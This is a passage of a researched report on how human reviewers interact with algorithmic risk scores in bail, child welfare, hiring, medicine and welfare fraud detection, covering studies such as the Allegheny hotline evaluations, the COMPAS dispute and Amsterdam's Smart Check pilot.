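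The judges' discretion also helped young defendants. The tool gave them high scores because young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges often consider youth a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculated that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. In a passage quoted by The Washington Informer, the two economists conclude that using the tool still put the young at a disadvantage. So young defendants fared better than if judges had strictly followed the tool, but worse than before it was introduced.

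*Disparate Interactions* (2019), a laboratory study by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, is consistent with the Kentucky result. People recruited online predicted whether defendants would get into trouble before trial. Those who saw a risk score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for White ones. Their predictions were also less accurate than the score, and they could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were.

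In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to preventing risk when they decided whom to detain. This widened the racial gap in detention because participants more often considered Black defendants high-risk. The magazine Government Technology reports that participants did not seem to notice the change in their thinking. The effect on the gap was small, at 1.9%, and none of the participants had a judge's training or responsibility. But the effect doesn't require prejudice, so a reviewer's good intentions would not prevent it.

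### Selective adherence

Selective adherence could explain why judges accepted leniency for some defendants more than for others. A reviewer who follows a score when it fits a belief about a group can create a gap that isn't in the score. If a score wrongly flags 10% of each group, and staff act on 50% of those flags in group A and 80% in group B, then 5% of A and 8% of B face an unjustified action.

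Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance, but other evidence contradicted the prediction. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, while others believed a human expert had. In the later experiments, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

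| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fit an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In a study of 904 participants, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. This selective adherence may therefore apply to advice in general, and automation may neither cause nor remove it.

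The effect did not replicate among civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made Dutch officials very aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may also generally be more careful than the public, or the effect in the previous experiment may have been due to chance. Repeating the experiment with officials in a country without such a scandal would help decide between these explanations.

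The null results for automation bias show that participants followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert, but they provide little evidence of how often people accept wrong advice from either. Zwaan and her colleagues drew the same distinction about doctors misled by ChatGPT.

Professionals may also follow recommendations selectively even when no group stereotype is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An officer with good judgement could protect people from a faulty system this way, but a prejudiced officer would also reject recommendations that might have corrected the prejudice. A fair score may therefore fail to make biased staff fairer.

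### When the skew comes from the advice

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical training to read summaries of mental health emergencies involving men and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, participants made the same choices whatever the man's race or religion. When a deliberately biased system recommended calling the police for African American and Muslim men, both groups called the police on these men more often.

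The same system had no such effect when it only flagged a risk of violence and left participants to choose the response. Apparently, people who had to decide what the flag implied relied on their own judgment of the emergency. Despite their professional knowledge, the clinicians were no less influenced by the explicit recommendation than the laypeople.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, found an even stronger effect in hiring. In the study, 528 people chose job candidates with comparable CVs for 16 occupations. Names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral AI. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

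Selective adherence is a poor fit for this result, because participants followed preferences in different directions. The design also gave them little reason to reject the AI's choice. When two candidates are equally good, accepting that choice doesn't lower the quality of the hire, and nothing in either CV contradicts it. The discrimination appears only across many choices, which someone filling a single vacancy never sees. This may not count as automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, but it is still unequal treatment, and an employer can't rely on the recruiter to catch it.

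Both experiments used deliberately biased advice, so they show what happens when advice is biased but not how often that occurs in practice. Participants also had less information than an employer who interviews candidates or a dispatcher who can question a caller.

### Allegheny County with and without its score

Two research teams have studied racial gaps at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, using different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with the results of following the score alone, using reports from August 2016 to July 2018 that staff were free to close or investigate. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children was 9 percentage points when staff decided, and would have been 20 points if the score alone had been followed.

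Workers told the researchers that they considered each report as a whole and made allowances for the score's limitations. One limitation was that the first version of the score used records of public benefits, public mental health services and criminal history, so it included more data on families who depended on the state than on those who could pay for private help.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide alone. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. The score predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, so some of the overrides that narrowed the gap may have left children at risk. Cheng and colleagues reply that workers were aiming at different outcomes. If so, accuracy on the model's target is a poor test of their decisions, but it remains unclear what a good test would be.

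*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the hotline's decisions before and after staff got the score. It used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, mostly about neglect, and left out those the county was legally required to investigate. Before the score, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Once they had the score, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or about a third. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

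Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points from 9.2. The display fault described earlier affected what staff saw for much of the period, but it did not affect this grouping because the researchers recalculated all scores with one version of the model. High scores usually triggered the mandatory flag, which made an investigation the default, so the gap shrank most where the county restricted staff discretion. Differences between individual screeners also shrank, as expected if the rule restrained those with the largest racial gaps.

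The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then partly rebounded, while the reduction among high-risk reports persisted. Without the default, staff may have gradually returned to their old habits.

The researchers used reports that always required an investigation as a comparison group and estimated that the gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half, or 1.7 percentage points. That estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar and more precise result. The investigators who visited families did not see the score, so it could affect removals only by changing which families they visited.

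A gap can shrink because an agency treats one group better or the other worse, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at apparent mistakes. The figures below are shares of all discretionary reports about each group.

| Apparent mistake | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff closed the report, and a child entered foster care within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
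| Staff investigated but substantiated nothing | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer in both groups, but missed cases fell proportionally more for White children. The gap in missed cases stayed at about 1.5 percentage points, while the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from 2.0 to 2.3, much as in the invented example where reviewers catch more mistakes in group A. This suggests that the tool mainly led staff to investigate high-risk White families they would previously have left alone. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much an investigation helps the child.

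Other changes around 2016 could have contributed to these results. But the county investigates every abuse report, and the share of those reports that were unsubstantiated rose over the same period, so a general trend does not explain the fall at the hotline. Another reason for caution is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, and both have interests in a company that sells data analysis. In an earlier independent evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, but their results suggested that accuracy had improved mainly for White children.

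The two Allegheny studies can both be right, although one credits the staff and the other credits the score, because staff and the score (with its default) each corrected part of the other's inequality. The gap was about 11 points with staff alone, would have been 20 with the score alone, and was 8 or 9 with both, depending on the sample.

### Results from other counties and a clinic

Randomised trials avoid the problem of other changes happening at the same time. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report one from Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. Little changed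 for lower-risk children. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

This is better evidence against a large harm than against a modest one. If a quarter of the children were Black and 10% of all children entered foster care, the estimated change in the racial gap would have a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. That is more than twice the change in removals that Rittenhouse and colleagues found in Allegheny, and an actual increase of 2 points could easily go undetected.

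Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite a trial by Grimon and Mills in which access to a score reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries, too. The workers seem to have used the time the score saved them to look at other important facts in the report. But only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the trial provides weaker evidence about disparities than its design would otherwise allow.

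Investigators who use risk scores may also narrow a racial gap while widening an economic one. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, analysed more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 counties, from before and after the counties adopted scoring tools. Once investigators had the tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for White children. But they confirmed it more often among children from poor families and those with high risk scores.

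The most common tool in that study flags any child with more than a 50% predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year. After a flag, the caseworker usually reviews the file in depth and a supervisor reviews it independently. A high score therefore brings extra scrutiny to families the state already knows a lot about. Effects varied by county, so the average across 121 counties may not predict the effect in any one of them.

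*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The actors read the same script, but half of the doctors saw a White man and half saw a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment, then could change their answers after getting advice from GPT-4.

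| Patient in the video | Correct answers before advice | Correct answers after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The doctors improved by about 18 percentage points in both groups, so the advice helped but neither widened nor narrowed the gap. The direction of the gap is odd, because an earlier study with the same videos had found that doctors' decisions were biased against the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call.

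For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared advice. The researchers checked that GPT-4's answers did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the doctors had no biased advice to pass on. The study shows that doctors can apply good advice evenly to one case. With 25 doctors in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups in how much the doctors improved.

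### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the studies by what they compare.

| Setting | Human decisions with the score or advice, compared with | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Judges' earlier decisions, and the recommendations alone | Wider than both |
| Virginia sentencing | Judges' earlier decisions | No clear change by race |
| Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues | The score alone | Narrower |
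| Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff's earlier decisions | Narrower |
| Northampton | Supervisors without the score | No sign of widening |
| 121 counties | Investigations before the tools | Narrower by race, wider by income |
| Emergency calls and hiring | People without advice | Wider when the advice was skewed |
| Chest pain | The same doctors before advice | Unchanged |

An agency can compare its reviewers' decisions with what the score alone would have produced to judge whether to keep the reviewers. If it is deciding whether to introduce a score, it needs to compare those decisions with the ones staff made before they had a score. Cheng and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, so their study doesn't prove that an agency's new tool will reduce inequality, though the tool may well do so.

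The quality of the score matters too, because people who closely follow a biased score reproduce its bias. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a sophisticated bail algorithm in New York City that did not use race as an input. The algorithm recommended release for White defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A judge who always followed it would reproduce that gap, and random overrides would add noise without correcting the bias. To narrow the gap, judges would need to override the algorithm mostly in cases where it wrongly recommends detaining Black defendants.

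The direction of overrides is more informative than their number. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny, staff could investigate a low-scoring family without permission but needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report. That rule stopped them from giving some high-risk White families the benefit of the doubt. The same rule could widen a gap elsewhere if scores were wrongly high for one group, because staff would need approval to act against them.

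Who can override a score can matter as much as the rule. In Allegheny, a hotline worker and a supervisor looked at the same report, while a Kentucky judge decided alone and could expect public blame for releasing the wrong person. Two offices using the same score could therefore get opposite results.

Few of the field studies could estimate how many of the score's mistakes reviewers caught in each group, because that requires knowing which flags were wrong. Most report how often each group was investigated, jailed or removed, and those rates reflect both correct and incorrect overrides. The gap between groups could shrink because reviewers corrected mistakes in group B or because they made new ones in group A.

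### What the outcome measures leave out

Equal investigation rates don't guarantee an equal chance of correct treatment, since children in one group may be in danger more often, for instance because more of their families are poor. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, estimated from whether children left at home entered foster care within six months. On that measure, the racial gap in investigations shrank but remained substantial. Reports about Black children were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced, and 6.2 to 7.2 points more likely afterwards.

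This measure assumes that removals reflect actual maltreatment. If officials remove Black children too readily, the data will exaggerate the danger to Black children, and some unjustified investigations will look justified. The researchers argue that the tool did not affect mistakes in removal decisions, so comparisons over time remain valid. Their argument is reasonable for estimates of how the gap changed, but less so for estimates of its size.

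A missed case also enters the data only if someone discovers it. When staff close a report and nobody contacts the authorities again, the decision counts as correct, even if the child was harmed. Groups under less scrutiny will therefore seem to have fewer missed cases. The county stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The same objection applies to studies that use new reports to judge whether a tool made children safer.

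Hotline staff also have no control over who gets reported. Just over half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although 13.5% of residents are Black. Relative to population, that is roughly six times the rate for everyone else. If staff investigated the same share of reports in both groups, Black families would still face about six times as many investigations per capita. Some of the difference probably reflects poverty and real need. But Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black, and more likely to overlook it when the child was White.

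Later decisions can add inequality too. In Michigan, a study that Eiermann cites attributed 81% of the unwarranted racial gap in foster-care placements to investigators and 19% to the staff who screen calls. In a system like that, a screening tool that removed the whole gap at the hotline would still leave most of the gap in placements.

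## Whether skewed inputs can be corrected without moving the unfairness elsewhere

Reviewers catch only some of a score's mistakes, so agencies have also tried to correct the score itself. To do this, they have to decide which error rates to equalise across groups. A 2016 dispute over an American criminal-justice tool made clear that a score usually cannot equalise all of them.

### The COMPAS dispute

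COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County in Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with court records from the following two years, counting any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

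| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was right about 60% of the time for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way for any defendant. It argued that an unbiased rule produces unequal error rates when groups differ in risk.

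Both sides had described the same table correctly. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know what share of flagged people will reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in the data raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects Northpointe's figure more than ProPublica's, because a flag was right less often than the table suggests, while the false-positive and false-negative rates hardly change.

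### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the dispute with one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend.

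| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags, if 60% of all flags are right | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The first group has more reoffenders, so the score correctly flags more people there. If 40% of flags are wrong in both groups, the score must also wrongly flag more people in the first group, even though that group has fewer people who don't reoffend.

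The formula follows from counting, so it holds for any method of sorting people, including a judge's intuition. If base rates differ and PPV is the same, the false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be equal unless the method flags no one wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result for whole scores instead of a single threshold.

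The formula shows that someone has to choose between fairness measures, but not that Northpointe's is the right one. An agency could decide that equal false-positive rates matter more. The different base rates also explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both races, the base rates would have produced false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of the actual 21.

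The argument also depends on the recorded base rates being accurate. Suppose that half the people in both groups reoffend, but the police catch every reoffender in the first group and only 60% of those in the second. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example. The unequal false-positive rates will then look like an unavoidable result of unequal behaviour, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate and the arithmetic allows a score that treats them alike.

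Nobody could discover this from the records, because the 200 reoffenders whom the police missed count as law-abiding. A prediction therefore appears wrong if it flags one of them and right if it doesn't. Chouldechova raises the same problem, citing FBI statistics that show US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. With so many crimes uncleared, groups could differ widely in how often their offenders get caught.

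### What each correction costs

Predicting something closer to what matters can reduce both the skew and the conflict between measures. The health score became much fairer when researchers trained it on illness instead of cost. A court, which knows only about the crimes that police discover, could predict only arrests for serious violence. These arrests may depend less on where police patrol, but the model would have fewer cases to learn from.

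Better measurement corrects the error at its source, but it costs money. A new instrument or formula can also introduce an error in the opposite direction, as the race-free kidney equation does.

A developer who cannot collect better data can change how much each past case counts in training, which is called reweighting. Suppose investigators found problems in 40 of 100 files from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. The developer counts each problem file in A as 1.25 files and each clean one as 0.83, and swaps these weights for B. Both groups now have a weighted total of 50 problem files and 50 clean ones, so the model no longer learns that belonging to B goes with having problems. This makes the model more accurate if prejudiced investigators caused the original difference, but worse at finding problems if the difference was real, and the developer can't tell from the files alone which is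 true.

Another option is to keep the score and set a separate threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases, because the alternatives can greatly increase other errors. To bring the false-positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate while keeping PPV equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Separate thresholds avoid this, but they make the same label more reliable for one group than the other. If both groups had the tool's overall error rates, the higher-risk label would be right for 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white ones. The court would also release some Black defendants with a higher estimated risk than white defendants it kept in jail.

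The law often rules out setting different thresholds for different groups. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American courts also apply their strictest test when the government classifies people by race. In the European Union, treating someone worse because of ethnic origin is direct discrimination, which the law allows only in narrow exceptions. Reweighting the training data is easier to defend because the finished model applies one threshold to everyone. It still requires data on each person's group, and European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin.

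Random checks are the best way to find out whether recorded base rates are accurate, because nobody's suspicion decides whom to examine. But if 3% of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 cases and burden about 970 honest claimants. Even if those checks covered 500 people from each of two groups, an agency could barely distinguish a fraud rate of 2% in one group from 4% in the other. Random selection also doesn't correct for investigators who judge one group's files more harshly.

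An agency can also drop the score. This removes the score's bias, but somebody must still choose whom to investigate unless the agency investigates everyone. Amsterdam did roughly that until 2007, when it stopped making home visits to every welfare applicant.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city knew about the childcare benefits affair and wanted to show that a public body could do this fairly. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their findings in 2025.

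In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

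The model gave each applicant a score based on 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the project, and tested for bias. The city also wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, according to TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026).

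The training data for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model were weaker than its safeguards. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the habits of the people who had chosen those cases. More than half of the files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

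Amsterdam then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 44% | Non-Dutch |
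| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% | Dutch |

The pattern closely resembles that of COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure understated the gap between groups for people whose applications were in order. In these data, 40% of non-Dutch applicants had applications in order, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7% on this measure, it would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

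The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

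Data scientists reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, and the gap in wrong flags almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Parents who cared for children full-time, already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared even worse by comparison, which the city had not checked for.

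In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking out those worth investigating. The bias also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, who had far fewer problems than the people in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has convincingly explained the reversal, though some of it may have been chance. If there were 800 applicants of each sex and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them overall, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men, which could easily happen by chance. The gap by nationality may be harder to explain this way, since Lighthouse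 Reports calls it substantial.

In the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee checked each flagged application before any investigation, and staff received training against automation bias. If the employees deferred to the flags anyway, some wrong flags would have counted as correct.

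Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not definitely say the model didn't discriminate. The city put its spending at roughly €535,000, but could not trace all of it. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, though the entry still contains the pre-pilot claim that the model treated groups more equally than staff did.

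### Fraud models elsewhere in Europe

Amsterdam is unusual because it looked for bias before it relied on its model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Most of what we know about these systems comes from outsiders.

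| System | Who examined it | People who were flagged or scored as riskier more often | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, welfare | City audit office, 2021; journalists, 2023 | Women, parents, people with a different first language | City suspended the model |
| DUO, Dutch student grants | Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit | Students with a migration background | Profile ended in 2023; state compensated students |
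| Sweden, benefit for parents of sick children | Journalists, 2024 | Women, people with a foreign background, low earners | Amnesty called for the agency to stop using it |
| France, family benefits | Campaigners and journalists, 2023 | People on low incomes, some disabled people | Court challenge from October 2024 |
| UK, advance payments of Universal Credit | The government department itself, 2024 | Differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality | Department kept using it |

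The inputs to Rotterdam's model were crude. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. The city's audit office criticised the model in 2021 and was milder in a second report, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

A system can cause the problem without machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes DUO's profile as a simple set of rules that, from 2012 to 2023, contributed to indirect discrimination, in which neutral-looking criteria put some groups at a disadvantage.

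These audits differ in what they can prove. Flagging one group more often is not a mistake if that group makes more errors, but an auditor cannot tell whether it does from the code or the scores alone. Algorithm Audit had results from random checks that DUO made in 2014 and 2017, which gave it some evidence about students whom nobody had suspected. The British analysis covered a model in use but did not test for differences by race. The department defended the model partly by saying that a human makes the final decision.

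### Reform or abolition

Among people who agree on what happened in Amsterdam, some want better models and more testing, while others want governments to stop scoring welfare applicants.

| Evidence | Reformers | Abolitionists |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers were biased too | Going back to them is also a choice, and nobody has corrected their bias | Welfare recipients had long complained of discrimination, and a model does not cure it |
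| Reweighting worked in tests and failed in the pilot | More testing might have fixed it | Fixing one group leaves countless combinations of groups unchecked |
| About 3% of applications are fraudulent | Better targeting would spare honest applicants | Scoring everyone to find so few is disproportionate |
| The city followed the recommended safeguards | Progress requires trial and error | Safeguards cannot justify a fundamentally bad idea |

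The reformers' best point is that these tools should be compared with the human decisions they would replace. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that Amsterdam returned to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, who audits such systems, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. After studying COMPAS, Chouldechova similarly argued against abandoning data-driven tools over negative headlines, because these tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

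In Amsterdam, however, the model wasn't more accurate in practice, so it offered little benefit to justify the risk. That is a good reason to stop using this model, but one short pilot with a badly set threshold can't prove that every such model will fail.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, would object even to an accurate model, because he doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, called on the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment because it affected fundamental rights. The city had dropped age and several other inputs after hearing from the council, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input". But the city went ahead with the experiment. More testing could not have settled this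 disagreement, because it is about what a government may do to people it has no particular reason to suspect.

De Zwart suggests building an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Skewed data could still cause it to overlook some groups more than others, but someone flagged by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

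## Which designs and working practices reduce over-reliance

Even a corrected score makes mistakes, and the people who use it have to catch them. A measure against over-reliance works if it reduces the number of wrong outputs people follow by clearly more than it increases the number of right outputs they reject. Experiments need to count both, because people who distrust every output also follow few wrong ones.

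### Explanations

Many developers show users why a system reached its result, for example by highlighting part of an X-ray or listing the facts that raised a score. They hope a doctor will reject a diagnosis of pneumonia if they see that the system based it on a shadow outside the lungs.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that this happens because reading every explanation closely takes effort, so people treat the mere presence of one as a sign that the system is competent.

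*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a larger medical test, in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

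Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. People can trace a highlighted path through a hard maze in seconds. A heatmap on an X-ray saves much less work, because the doctor still has to decide what the highlighted shadow is.

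Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and concluded that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. The range of suitable explanations is therefore narrow, and it probably differs between a trainee and a consultant.

Language models can explain their answers in prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap but can be persuasive when wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with images. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answers in one of three formats.

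| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

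The list of five options did the most harm, although doctors learn to draw up such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. The format also made GPT-4 more accurate, so radiologists who saw it had better advice. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, which also left fewer cases to compare. A hospital could reasonably choose this format because it produces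 better answers. It shouldn't expect doctors to catch more wrong answers than they would with a bare diagnosis, and they will have about three times as many words to read.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can instead use cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they accept advice. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

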